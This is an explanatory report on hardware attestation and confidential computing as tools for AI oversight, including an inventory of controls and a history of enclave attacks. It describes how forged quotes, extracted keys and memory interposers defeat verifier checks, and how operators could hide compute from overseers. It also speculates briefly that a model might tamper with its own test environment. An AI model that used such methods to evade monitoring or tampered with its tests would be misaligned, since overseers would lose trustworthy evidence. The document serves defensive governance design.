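# Designing AI oversight that degrades gracefully when the hardware root of trust breaks

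## How a chip proves what software it is running

Remote attestation lets a computer prove to someone elsewhere what software it has loaded. The processor computes a cryptographic hash of the software, a short string that changes if even one byte of the software does. It then signs the hash with a key that traces back to secrets inside the chip. Cloud customers use remote attestation to check that a rented machine is running the program they uploaded and that the cloud company cannot read their data.

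People who work on AI governance have also taken up attestation as a way to check what an AI developer's machines do without relying on the developer's word or reading users' conversations. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes how a treaty auditor could request attestations from all of a company's deployments, much as a user's app already requests one before it opens a private chat session.

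In an attestation scheme, an operator runs the machine and has physical access to it, a verifier (a party or program) checks the proof of what software the machine is running, and an overseer (a regulator, an auditor, a treaty body or a team inside the company) acts on the result. All three depend on a root of trust, the hardware and built-in secret keys that every later security claim about the machine relies on. Researchers have broken this kind of hardware repeatedly since 2018, and some of the breaks from 2025 and 2026 let an attacker forge the proofs. People designing oversight schemes that use attestation therefore need to understand how the proofs work and plan for a period when they can't be trusted.

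### One attestation from start to finish

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) are an early and much-studied version. SGX creates enclaves, also called trusted execution environments (TEEs), which are parts of a processor meant to keep code and data safe from the machine's operator. Each SGX enclave holds a single application. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on SGX by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, describes SGX as designed for machines where the operating system, the hypervisor (the program that manages virtual machines) and the firmware may all be hostile. The components that must work correctly, called the trusted computing base (TCB), are the processor, its microcode, a few enclaves that Intel writes and signs, and the runtime library inside the application.

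When the machine loads the enclave, the processor hashes the parts of the initial code and data that the developer chose to include. The resulting hash is called the measurement. The enclave then obtains a report from the processor containing the measurement and some information about the platform. At this stage, only other enclaves on the same machine can verify the report, because the processor authenticates it with a symmetric key that outsiders cannot use.

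A special program, the Quoting Enclave, verifies the report and signs it with a private key called the attestation key. The signed message is called the quote, and an outsider can check it.

The signature would mean little by itself, since anyone can generate a key and sign things with it. The verifier also needs a certificate chain, which is a series of signed statements, each confirming the key below it, that ends at a key the verifier already accepts. Intel (2025) describes its chain in its quote library specification. The Quoting Enclave generates the attestation key and puts a hash of it into a report about itself. Another Intel program, the Provisioning Certification Enclave, signs that report with a provisioning key it derives from secrets in the processor's fuses. Intel publishes a certificate for the matching public key. The provisioning key is specific to one processor or platform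 and to its patch level, so the verifier can learn both from the certificate.

In the older arrangement that van Schaik and colleagues describe, the verifier sent each quote to an Intel server for checking. Verifiers can now check quotes themselves, using certificates, revocation lists and patch-level data from Intel's Provisioning Certification Service. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, lists checks of signature, measurement and freshness, and Intel's procedure adds the patch level.

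- Signature: the verifier follows the chain up to the vendor's root certificate and looks up whether the vendor has revoked any certificate along the way. The verifier should already hold its own copy of the root, since an attacker on the network could substitute a fake one.
- Measurement: the verifier compares the hash in the quote with a value computed in advance from software it has approved.
- Freshness: the verifier sends a random number, called a nonce, and the software puts it into a field of the report that it can fill as it likes. A recording of an old quote will have the wrong number.
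- Patch level: the verifier compares the machine's firmware and software versions with the vendor's current list.

The last check leaves the most room for judgment. Intel's library returns a graded result. The best is "OK", and lower grades mean that the machine needs a configuration change, that the enclave's own software must contain certain defences, or that the machine is out of date. Only an invalid signature, a revoked certificate or an unspecified failure is final. For the other results, the verifier may set its own policy. Intel gives the example of a verifier that allows a longer grace period, accepting an out-of-date machine as long as it has the fix for a particular past vulnerability. "The attestation passed" can therefore mean quite different things under different verifiers' policies, so an overseer should know which policy applies.

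### Whole virtual machines

Developers had to write software specifically for SGX. Most newer deployments use confidential virtual machines, which put an entire operating system and its applications inside the protected area. Intel's version is TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

The measurement has to cover much more here. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain how AMD builds it up one page of memory at a time:

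new digest = SHA-384(previous digest, hash of the page, its address, its type, its permissions)

Each step includes the previous digest, so the final value depends on every page, its location and the loading order. In a typical launch, it covers the firmware, the Linux kernel, the initial file system, the kernel's command line and the processor's starting state. It leaves out whatever the machine loads later, such as disks it mounts or code it downloads. TDX has extra registers that can record components loaded after launch. AMD has no equivalent, according to *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025).

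The verifier can only predict the right measurement if the software builds identically every time, and Asad and colleagues note that a timestamp inside a binary is enough to cause a mismatch. The measurement must also cover everything that affects what the software does. If it omits a relevant feature flag or environment variable, an operator can change the software's behaviour without changing the hash. Gloria Z points to an audit of WhatsApp's private AI system by the security firm Trail of Bits, which put heavy emphasis on this problem. Even a complete measurement does not keep out people with legitimate access. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) observe in *EnclaveX* that an administrator of Kubernetes, the standard software for managing cloud applications, can open a session inside a confidential virtual machine and read its data. They therefore measure the individual application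 as well, and give it decryption keys only after that check succeeds.

The signing also differs between vendors. On AMD chips, a separate security processor on the same die signs the report directly, with a key derived from the chip's fused secrets and its firmware versions. On TDX, the virtual machine sends its report to be signed by a quoting enclave, which is an SGX enclave outside the virtual machine. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) stress in *Poster* that, as a result, SGX and TDX attestation both rely on the same Provisioning Certification Enclave. A verifier therefore gains very little by accepting either kind of quote as a backup for the other.

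### Joining the GPU to the CPU

Large AI models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory and so need their own attestation. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes NVIDIA's version. Each GPU leaves the factory with a secret identity key in its hardware. At startup, the GPU derives an attestation key from measurements of its firmware and a secret stored in its fuses, and the identity key signs the attestation key's certificate. A chain of five certificates links the attestation key to NVIDIA's root.

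The GPU's verifier is usually a program inside the confidential virtual machine that uses the GPU. It sends a nonce, checks the certificate chain, queries an NVIDIA service to see whether any certificate has been revoked, and compares the 64 measurement records in the GPU's report with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for that driver and firmware. The GPU and the virtual machine also establish keys to encrypt the traffic between them, because the operator can watch the connection.

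A remote overseer still needs to know that a particular GPU belongs to a particular virtual machine. *C8s* (2026) explains that an NVIDIA GPU can run in confidential mode only beside a CPU that supports it, and that the CPU anchors the combined attestation. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) shows one way to link the two, in which software in the virtual machine embeds the GPU's report in the user-data field of the TDX quote so that one signature covers both. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes an arrangement in which a remote party checks a TDX quote together with a GPU report, and the GPU releases its session keys only after the chain validates.

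However, the join is only as trustworthy as the CPU's signature, so for AI workloads, a break in the CPU can make the GPU's evidence unreliable too. Once Chuang and colleagues had subverted TDX attestation, they could present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own and run workloads with no protection. This did not require the GPU's keys to leak.

### Isolation, software and custody

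*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay on an Ethereum research forum by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, separates three claims that people often conflate when they treat a valid quote as proof that a machine is secure. The first is isolation, which means that the operator's software cannot read or alter the data. The second is that the machine loaded the promised program. The third is custody, which means that whoever holds the machine will not tamper with it and that it is physically protected against others who might.

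Standard attestation covers a machine's isolation and software, but gives no evidence about who has custody of it. Rezabek and colleagues explain that the quote certifies what code is running, but not where the processor is. The Ritual essay points out that because Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, anyone with a suitable Intel server can boot the same firmware in a basement, and the TDX attestation will look like one from a Google data centre.

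Isolation depends on who has physical custody of the hardware. Memory encryption protects against someone who removes a memory chip and reads it later, but not reliably against an interposer, a device that sits between processor and memory to observe or alter the traffic. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) both classify such physical attacks as out of scope for the companies' products, and AMD plans no mitigation. As Asad and colleagues describe, the threat model assumes that the hosting company can't be trusted to manage the software but will leave the hardware alone.

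Chip vendors do not promise that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access", but RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of a guide for users of AI systems, repeats a company's statement that they are.

The gap may be tolerable for an ordinary cloud customer, since a large provider has guards, locked buildings and a reputation to lose. It is much harder to accept in AI oversight, where the operator may be the party under inspection. Gloria Z makes this point about treaties, whose verifiers would face states with physical access to the chips and possibly influence over the vendors. Some cloud companies add a custody endorsement, a signed statement of who physically controls a machine, but the standard quote does not include one.

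A measurement identifies a program but does not show that the program is trustworthy. A backdoored system has a hash as valid as any other, and a compromise after launch leaves the measurement unchanged. Bicakci, who proposes attestation for public agencies that use AI to help assess grant applications, accepts the same limit. Attestation can show that the declared model processed the unaltered application, but audits and human reviewers are needed to judge whether the score was fair.

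### Why a copied key is worse than a leak

An attacker who reads the memory of one enclave learns the secrets it held. The damage can spread if many machines share a secret. Chuang and colleagues, for example, took a private key from one enclave of the Secret Network, a blockchain, and used it to obtain the master key for the whole network. The enclave's quote was still correct about the software, because the stated program was running on a real chip even though the isolation had failed.

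An attacker with a copy of the attestation key, or of the key that certifies it, can sign attestation reports for software that never ran on protected hardware, or never ran at all. Chuang and colleagues extracted Intel's provisioning key from a fully patched machine and could then sign any SGX or TDX report. Van Schaik and colleagues had earlier built an emulator that runs enclaves outside SGX and passes remote attestation with extracted keys.

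A forged report is hard to catch because it can pass all of the verifier's checks. The signature is valid because the key is genuine. The forger can write any measurement into the report and sign a new quote on request, so the nonce is fresh. The patch level also passes if the key came from a patched machine. For one generation of AMD chips, Asad and colleagues report that researchers extracted a root secret that lets an attacker forge reports for any firmware version, so even a stricter patch requirement would not help.

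An AI developer with a copied key could report that a machine was running an approved model when it was actually training something else. An Intel provisioning certificate belongs to one processor or platform, so a verifier might notice if a whole data centre appeared to share one. But an ordinary check of a single quote would not reveal the forgery.

### What it means to degrade gracefully

Graceful degradation means that when the hardware root of trust breaks, oversight weakens in known steps, someone notices the loss, the loss is bounded, and trust can be restored.

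A control that relies on quotes alone has none of these properties. If an overseer accepts a developer's account of its workloads because every machine returns a valid quote, the whole account becomes unreliable once the developer can forge quotes, yet the overseer's results look the same as before. Asad and colleagues see SEV-SNP's concentrated trust as an advantage because a compromise of AMD's silicon or firmware would be "a single well-defined event". A cloud customer may reasonably prefer this to trusting a provider's entire staff and software, but an overseer who relies only on quotes could lose all assurance about the developer's workloads in that one event.

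Rezabek and colleagues' design is an example of partial loss. It combines the TDX quote with evidence from a Trusted Platform Module, a separate security component whose certificate comes from the cloud provider in this scheme, to show that the machine is in that provider's data centre. If the link between the two fails, the verifier loses the evidence about location but keeps the ordinary protection of TDX. The designer knows this in advance, but for the loss to be fully graceful, the designer must also decide how anyone would detect the failure and what it would take to rely on the link again.

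## Which AI controls depend on that proof, and what each loses without it

Before deciding how a control should behave after a hardware break, its designer needs to record what the overseer concludes from a valid quote, which secrets the enclave holds, and what happens to both when something fails. Some controls use attestation mainly to keep data private and others use it to establish what a developer did, so the same break can ruin one control and barely affect another.

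The inventory should keep three kinds of failure apart:

- Forged quote: someone signs a false statement about the software, and the overseer believes it.
- Leaked secret: the operator reads data out of the enclave, but what the quote says about the software is still true.
- Altered execution: the quote is genuine and the hash is right, but the program behaves differently from the approved version because something outside the measurement changed it.

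One failure can lead to another. If the attestation key leaks, whoever holds it can forge quotes, and a party that trusts a forged quote and sends its data to the machine loses that data as well. Recovery depends on the failure, since a software update can often correct altered execution, but nobody can recall model weights once a copy is out.

### Private inference that outsiders can audit

Apple, Google and Meta run AI models for users on servers designed so that the company's own staff cannot see inside them. The user's device checks the server's attestation before sending a prompt, and an overseer could run the same check to learn which software handles the prompts.

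Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 on its own chips. In June 2026 it extended the service to Google's data centres, using Intel TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. InfoQ (2026) described this as a preview that would run through the summer while Apple's own servers stayed in use. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, any component that could leak user data must have attestation rooted in hardware from at least two independent vendors. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the Google machines in the fleet. If the design works as described, a forged Intel quote alone should not get a rogue server accepted. According to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), Apple and Google also built an open-source host stack, so outsiders can inspect the software underneath the virtual machine.

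Google's service, Private AI Compute, runs Gemini models on the company's custom chips, and TechInformed lists features of the Pixel 10 phone and the Recorder app among the service's first uses. Google's *Private AI Compute* presents the "integrated Google tech stack" as a strength. That integration also means an overseer relies on one company for the chip, the data centre and the software.

WhatsApp's service, which uses AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA GPUs, offers the best public evidence on altered execution. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. The measurement left out some configuration settings and some tables that describe the hardware to the operating system, and a malicious insider could have exploited either gap without breaking the chip. Attestations also contained no fresh value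 from the user's device, so someone who compromised one enclave once could have kept presenting its old quote from a fake server. This would have harmed the user as much as a forged quote. Meta fixed these flaws before launch, left eight minor issues unaddressed, and gave reasons for each.

A leak does more harm as people share more with such services. WhatsApp's AI service began with message summaries and writing suggestions. Help Net Security's *WhatsApp adds Incognito Chat for private Meta AI conversations* describes a newer feature for whole conversations with the AI, including questions about health and the law.

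### Safety tests in which both sides keep their secrets

An evaluator who sends test questions through a company's ordinary interface reveals them to the company, which may later train on them, even by accident. If the company instead gives the evaluator its model weights, it risks losing control of them. An enclave gives the two sides a machine that neither can look into.

The UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined tried running an AI evaluation in a secure enclave in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the process took 28 minutes. Moving the files and running the test took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time writing, reviewing and approving the code. The trial used no real secrets. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology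 dataset stood in for the institute's confidential questions.

Real secrets went into an enclave in 2026. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe tests of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unreleased prompts from the benchmark group MLCommons and from Singapore's AI safety institute. The procedure runs as follows:

1. One party rents the enclave. Its only special power is to switch the machine off.
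2. Both parties ask the enclave for a signed hash of its software and check it.
3. Each uploads its code and its secret files. Either may black out parts of the code, as long as those parts call only functions from an agreed list that cannot send data out.
4. Both approve the code, the enclave runs it, and the agreed party or parties receive the result.

The Gemini tests fell short of this in places. The model's code used proprietary components, so the evaluators could not check all of it against the list. AVERI, the nonprofit that ran the MLCommons test, knew this and accepted it. Outsiders could not rebuild the operating system image, and a Google service verified the attestation report.

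Trask and colleagues say that an enclave protects its users unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude. But in these tests Google owned the model, ran the cloud and verified the attestation, so an evaluator hiding questions from Google had to rely partly on Google. The pilot is good evidence that large organisations will put real secrets into an enclave, but weak evidence that the enclave would have stopped Google if it had tried to read the questions. InfoQ reports that the certificate company DigiCert now provides independent attestation alongside Google's own verification, which might ease the problem in later tests.

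Auditors may also want to look inside a model. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a trial in which the Brussels think tank Pour Demain ran an interpretability tool on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, inside a protected system of eight GPUs. Confidential computing slowed the work by 33 to 38%, compared with 5 to 7% for ordinary use of a model. Most of the extra delay came from the many additional encrypted messages that the tool requires the CPU and GPU to exchange.

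In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) link the test to the model that people later use. Their enclave publishes a signed result to a public log, and each user's session includes an attestation quote showing that the same model produced that result. They built a prototype with a small Llama model on Amazon's enclaves. They also suggest running the audit on several vendors' hardware so that each party can choose which attestation to trust. This makes a false result harder to pass off, but it puts the weights and test questions into more enclaves, and breaking any one of them is enough to leak both. Before adding a second vendor, a designer has to decide whether forgery or leakage would do more harm.

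Altered execution is a particular worry when the program under test can interfere with the test. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model tampered with its own test environment, the hash would stop matching and the machine would halt. But a launch measurement does not change when memory changes later, so detecting the tampering would require a further mechanism that keeps checking during the run.

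### Signed records of training and inference

An overseer could ask a company for a log of what it does with its chips. Gloria Z describes entries that record which model a server used, on what data, with what outputs and when, with hashes in place of the data itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists claims about training that a developer might one day prove through an enclave: that it ran a particular safety evaluation, left out a prohibited dataset, or stayed below a limit on total computation. Researchers have built small prototypes of parts of this, but the control as a whole is still a proposal.

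Forged attestation quotes do the most damage here because the overseer receives only the log. A leak of weights or customer data would harm the company, but the log would stay accurate.

Gloria Z warns that two models that behave differently could share a hash if the scheme does not fix the order of a model's values, or hashes them too early in the loading process. The log would then show the approved model while a different one ran.

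### Proof that a safety filter ran

Developers of AI agents often say that a filter checks their agent's replies, but users can't confirm it. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) put an open-source filter and a wrapper program into an enclave, which measures both and then loads the developer's private agent. On request, the enclave produces a quote containing the wrapper's hash and a hash of the user's message and the reply, which shows the user that this reply went through this filter.

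In the prototype on Amazon's enclaves, verification caught every simulated cheat, whether the developer had changed the filter, the quote or the reply. None of the cheats involved a stolen signing key, so the test shows only that the checks work when the hardware hasn't been compromised. Running in the enclave increased response time by about a third.

The proof covers less than a user might assume. One of the filters, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples in the trial. The prototype also reached Llama Guard through an outside company's service, so the quote showed that the program had asked for a verdict but not which model gave it. A dishonest developer can also study an open-source filter and craft replies that get past it. Jin and colleagues say that their method "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety".

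A leak from the enclave mostly harms the developer, because the enclave's main secret is the developer's agent, including its private instructions, and the design never guaranteed that users' messages would be hidden from the developer. A forged quote harms users, who receive unfiltered replies with a valid-looking proof attached.

### Chip licences and location checks

In the chip-licensing proposals that Ansari reviews, the regulator signs a time-limited licence and the chip checks it. If the regulator does not renew the licence, the chip slows down or stops. RAND has described a version in which an unlicensed GPU falls to 1% of its normal performance. Another design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each able to shut off a piece of essential logic.

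A basic licence needs no quote, because the chip only has to check the regulator's signature. The regulator needs attestation if it wants to know, before renewing, which chip the request comes from, what firmware it runs or how much computing it has done. Someone could then get a renewal with a forged quote. The regulator's signing key is even more valuable, since a thief could use it to license any chip. This key is kept outside the chips, so the inventory should list it separately. If someone disables the licence check inside a chip, refusing to renew the licence has no effect, and the regulator may not find out.

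Location checks are meant to reveal whether exported chips have ended up somewhere they should not be. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which gives an upper limit on the distance:

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time / 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within about 1,500 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

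The timing of a reply locates whatever holds the key. If someone copies the key out of the chip, the timing locates the copy, and the chip could be anywhere. Altered firmware is less of a threat as long as the key stays in the chip, because it can delay a reply and make the chip seem farther away but cannot make the reply arrive sooner.

In April 2026 Ansari rated software-based location checks as "near-term", meaning they need engineering but no new research. Hardware-enforced licences still needed research and development.

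### The inventory

| Control | Status in late 2026 | What a valid quote tells the overseer | Secrets at stake | After a forged quote | After a leaked secret | After altered execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private inference | Deployed; Apple's extension to Google Cloud began as a preview | Approved software handles users' prompts | Prompts, replies, session keys | Users send prompts to an unprotected server | Conversations on that machine become readable | Approved software may copy or divert messages |
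| Confidential safety tests | Piloted | A particular model took a particular test and got this result | Model weights, test questions, private code | Secrets reach an unprotected machine; the result may be invented | Weights or questions are out for good; the result still stands | The result may not reflect the model or test named |
| Signed workload records | Proposed, with small prototypes | A machine ran the declared model or training job | Weights, training data, user data | The log describes work that never happened | The company or its users lose data; the log stays accurate | The log names one workload while another runs |
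| Proof that a filter ran | Prototype | This reply passed through this filter | The developer's agent | Unfiltered replies carry a valid-looking proof | The developer loses its private agent; the proof still holds | The agent may bypass the filter |
| Chip licensing | Proposed | Which chip wants a licence, and its firmware or usage | The chip's identity key; outside the chip, the regulator's signing key | The regulator renews a licence it should refuse | Someone can impersonate the chip or issue licences | The chip runs without a valid licence |
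| Location checks | Proposed; software version rated near-term | The chip is within a certain distance of a server | The chip's identity key | The chip appears to be somewhere it is not | A copied key answers in the chip's place | Replies may come late, but not early |

### A dishonest employee or a hostile state

The likelihood of these failures depends on the opponent. A cloud customer mostly fears a dishonest employee or a provider that cuts corners. A treaty overseer may face a state that owns the machines, has influence over the chip maker and wants to train a forbidden model in secret. In that setting, Gloria Z considers it probably unacceptable to rely only on chip vendors headquartered in a single country.

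Several of the designs above fit only the cloud case. Trask and colleagues write that a cloud provider could not recover the data even by physically inspecting the memory, but that does not reliably hold against an interposer. PPC Land reports that Meta, in its white paper on the WhatsApp service, also acknowledges that neither the memory on its NVIDIA GPUs nor the links between Hopper-generation GPUs are encrypted. Meta considers the GPU memory well enough protected, partly by the chip's packaging. A company worried about its own staff can reasonably accept that judgment, though an inspector dealing with a state laboratory probably should not.

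Ansari divides attackers into three levels. Commercial firms would mostly look for flaws in firmware and licence checks. Well-funded groups outside government could also measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage. States could open chips and edit their circuits. Ansari argues that even a state could not do this to thousands of chips one at a time, and that a backdoor inserted during manufacturing is the more serious threat. The sensible goal would then be tamper evidence, meaning that an attack on the equipment leaves traces inspectors can find, as in nuclear inspections.

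This argument doesn't fully hold for attestation, because a state that could sign thousands of quotes with one extracted key would not need to open thousands of chips. The overseer could catch this only if the verifier checks for a single certificate appearing in too many places. Tamper evidence also requires inspectors who can get to the chips.

### One deployment and the rest of the site

Even with perfect hardware, a quote describes only one deployment. Gloria Z points out that the operator can start a second virtual machine on the same computer with a different model or no monitoring. Neither virtual machine can inspect the other, so the first one's quote remains correct but doesn't reveal the second.

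A small hidden share is enough to matter. Gloria Z imagines a site with 10,000 GPUs, each doing 10^15 operations per second, where the operator diverts 1% of the capacity:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.01 = 10^17 operations per second

At that rate, the site would take 10^7 seconds, or a little under four months, to reach 10^24 operations, the "strict threshold" in a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). This rough estimate assumes that the chips run at full speed, so a real run would take longer. Still, an overseer would have to account for about 99% of the site's computing to rule out such a run.

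Requiring every chip to attest would help with the chips the overseer knows about. Google says that only attested workloads run on the trusted nodes of Private AI Compute. This is the right kind of rule, but it covers only those nodes. To show that the rest of a site is idle or compliant, an overseer needs evidence from outside the enclave, such as measurements of power use and network traffic.

### Fixable flaws or unfinished research

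Gloria Z, who wrote her assessment in June 2026 during a fellowship at MIRI, concludes that the "security issues are numerous and fixable". She expects years of testing and repair to reduce these flaws, which include side channels, physical attacks and incomplete measurements. She is less confident about the treaty problem as a whole. She knows of no settled design for proving that a company has declared all its computing, or for removing the need to trust the vendors that create and certify the chips' keys.

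Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy lists workload attestation that meets the standard governance would need as "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototypes. It lists attestation built on existing commercial enclaves as near-term. These ratings are one author's reading of the published literature, and one of the reasons given is partly out of date. Ansari says confidential computing on GPUs does not yet support several GPUs at once, but Pour Demain's trial used eight. Frontier training uses hundreds or thousands, so the objection is weaker than it was but still stands.

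Neither author thinks the technology is ready for a treaty, and they differ mainly on how it could become ready. Gloria Z expects commercial demand for private AI to pay for much of the work. Ansari wants governments to fund the research and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and another four years to deploy them widely.

Ansari has the stronger case when the opponent is a state. Companies have good reason to fix flaws like those in WhatsApp's service, because such flaws threaten their own customers. But Gloria Z herself notes that a company gains little from making its product withstand extreme adversaries, which are the ones a treaty has to deal with.

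## How enclaves have been broken, from Foreshadow to the attacks of 2026

University researchers have published serious attacks on enclaves almost every year since 2018. Some attacks exposed only the data inside one enclave. Others let the researchers forge a quote that a verifier would accept, either by copying an attestation key or by making a genuine chip sign a false statement about its software.

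Descriptions of these attacks usually list the access an attacker needs, but those requirements offer less protection in AI oversight, where the attacker may be the operator under inspection. Most of the software attacks require control of the operating system or the hypervisor. An outside hacker would have to work hard to get that control, but the operator has it from the start, along with physical access to the machine. The operator would then need only the money to buy the equipment and the skill to use it.

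### Software attacks on Intel, 2018 to 2022

*Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018) showed that software alone could read the entire memory of an SGX enclave, even if the enclave had no bugs and was not running. The attack exploited speculative execution, in which the processor saves time by starting work before it has finished checking whether the work is allowed. Intel confirmed that Foreshadow affected all its Skylake and Kaby Lake Core processors with SGX.

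The researchers could read the Quoting Enclave like any other enclave, so they obtained attestation keys. They used these keys to convince a remote party that code running outside SGX was in a genuine enclave. Intel's attestation was anonymous at the time, so a verifier could tell that a genuine Intel chip had signed a quote, but not which one. A single stolen key therefore put every SGX machine under suspicion. Intel responded by updating its microcode, the low-level code inside a processor. Operating systems and hypervisors also needed updates.

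Van Bulck and colleagues thought a victim was unlikely to notice the attack. It leaves no trace in ordinary logs, and an attacker with full control of the machine can probably edit the logs anyway. A lack of reported thefts is therefore weak evidence that nobody has stolen a key this way.

Four later attacks on SGX also needed privileged software but no equipment:

- Plundervolt (December 2019) affected Core processors from the sixth to the tenth generation. Privileged software could lower the processor's voltage far enough to cause errors inside an enclave, and researchers recovered cryptographic keys from the faulty results. Intel's update let computer makers lock the voltage interface, and attestation shows whether they have.
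- SGAxe (June 2020) affected Core processors released up to late 2019. Data leaked from the processor's cache, and researchers extracted attestation keys from a machine with every available update. Intel issued more microcode and replaced the keys.
- CrossTalk (June 2020) affected many desktop and laptop processors and some small-server Xeons. The processor's cores shared a buffer that leaked data, so a program on one core could learn secrets from an enclave on another. Researchers recovered an enclave's private signing key. Intel repaired the flaw with microcode.
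- ÆPIC Leak (August 2022) affected Ice Lake processors, including third-generation Xeon servers. A component that manages interrupts returned leftover data from inside the chip. Researchers extracted several kinds of key within seconds, including attestation keys. Intel issued microcode and updated its SGX software.

Researchers obtained attestation keys in three of the five attacks, largely because Intel keeps those keys in the Quoting Enclave. The Quoting Enclave is itself an enclave, so a flaw that exposes enclaves in general also exposes the key used to attest to them. An update could repair all five flaws, but a key copied before the update would remain usable, so a vendor also has to replace keys and get verifiers to refuse the old ones.

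TDX, Intel's newer technology, has also had software flaws. In November 2026, *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reported critical vulnerabilities in TDX software. They were among more than 200 vulnerabilities that Intel and AMD disclosed that month, some of which had no fix yet.

### Devices on the memory bus

A server keeps most of its data in separate memory modules, and the processor encrypts what it sends there. In current server products, this encryption has two gaps. The same data written to the same address always produces the same scrambled text, so someone watching the traffic can recognise repeats. The encryption also lacks a guarantee engineers call freshness, so the processor can't tell whether the data it reads back is out of date.

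BadRAM (December 2024) exploited a simpler flaw, the processor's failure to check the size a memory module reported. The attack needed brief access to the modules and about $10 of equipment. Wilke, one of the researchers, writes in a University of Lübeck dissertation that it let them forge SEV-SNP attestation reports, but that SGX and TDX already had defences. AMD fixed the flaw with a firmware update.

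Two attacks at the end of September 2025 used interposers on servers with the older DDR4 memory. Battering RAM used a device costing about $50. It got past vendors' start-up checks, gave researchers read and write access to SGX enclaves, and defeated SEV-SNP's attestation. WireTap used less than $1,000 of equipment, much of it second-hand, and only recorded memory traffic. Researchers recovered an SGX attestation key from repeats in the encrypted data. Intel describes both attacks as specific to third-generation Xeon platforms.

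In October 2025 the WireTap team published TEE.fail, an attack that works on the newer DDR5 memory, again with less than $1,000 of equipment. Intel lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6 as affected. With it, Chuang and colleagues extracted Intel's provisioning key from a fully patched machine and passed off another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own. The same method exposed data from protected virtual machines on AMD servers. AMD describes the damage as a loss of confidentiality, and the key that signs AMD's attestation reports stays inside the security processor.

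Later interposers were cheaper and harder to detect. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes one that drops writes to memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. The parts cost $159 per device in a batch of ten, not counting labour or development. An attacker needs one short visit to install it, plus control of the hypervisor and BIOS, and does everything else in software. The device runs at full speed, whereas earlier DDR5 interposers were bulky and forced the memory to run more slowly, which an inspector might have noticed.

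DDRop, which became public in September 2026, works against TDX, the server version of SGX, and SEV-SNP. On TDX, the researchers read the memory of someone else's protected virtual machine. They also launched their own virtual machine with software of their choice and got a valid report that it contained a trusted workload.

Intel offers a stronger memory setting, cryptographic integrity, on newer Xeons. According to De Meulemeester and colleagues, it would stop attackers from using DDRop to tamper with other people's virtual machines, but they could still forge the measurements of their own. The setting would give a cloud customer most of the protection they wanted, but not an overseer, because the overseer is inspecting the operator's own virtual machines.

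### The argument over scope

Intel and AMD both treat interposers as out of scope, and Intel kept that position when TEE.fail extended WireTap to DDR5. There is a reasonable engineering case for it. The original SGX checked that memory was current, but only for a small region, at first 128 megabytes. A cloud server has to protect thousands of times as much, and checking all of it would slow the server and use more memory. The vendors dropped the check to make large workloads practical. They also publish what their products do not cover. AMD points to a table in its SEV-SNP technical paper that excludes physical attacks, so a careful customer can learn this before buying.

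De Meulemeester and colleagues counter that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, whose technicians can reach the racks. They add that someone could plant a device while a server is in transit, or a government could compel access. The low price also weakens the vendors' position. When physical attacks needed an expensive laboratory, vendors could say that few people were able to carry them out, but anyone who can afford an AI data centre can afford a $159 attack.

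AMD has also been less strict in practice than its scope statement suggests. *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack that requires physical access and could let someone run their own code on AMD's security processor. AMD says the attack is outside its threat model but still released fixes in December 2025 as "defense-in-depth". It handled BadRAM the same way. AMD seems to fix vulnerabilities to physical attacks when a firmware update is enough, and to decline when the fix would need different hardware.

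The case against the vendors is stronger in AI oversight, where the operator may be the party under inspection, but the designer can't change what the vendors support. When vendors call an attack "out of scope", machines already installed will stay vulnerable to it, and protection has to come from locks, seals, inspectors or other evidence.

### AMD's security processor

AMD chips keep the attestation key in the security processor rather than in an enclave, so a program that reads protected memory does not obtain it. Asad and colleagues describe an exception, in which researchers extracted the root secret from one generation of AMD chips. Most recent forgeries don't require extracting the key. Researchers interfere with the information that the security processor relies on, and it then signs a false report with its genuine key.

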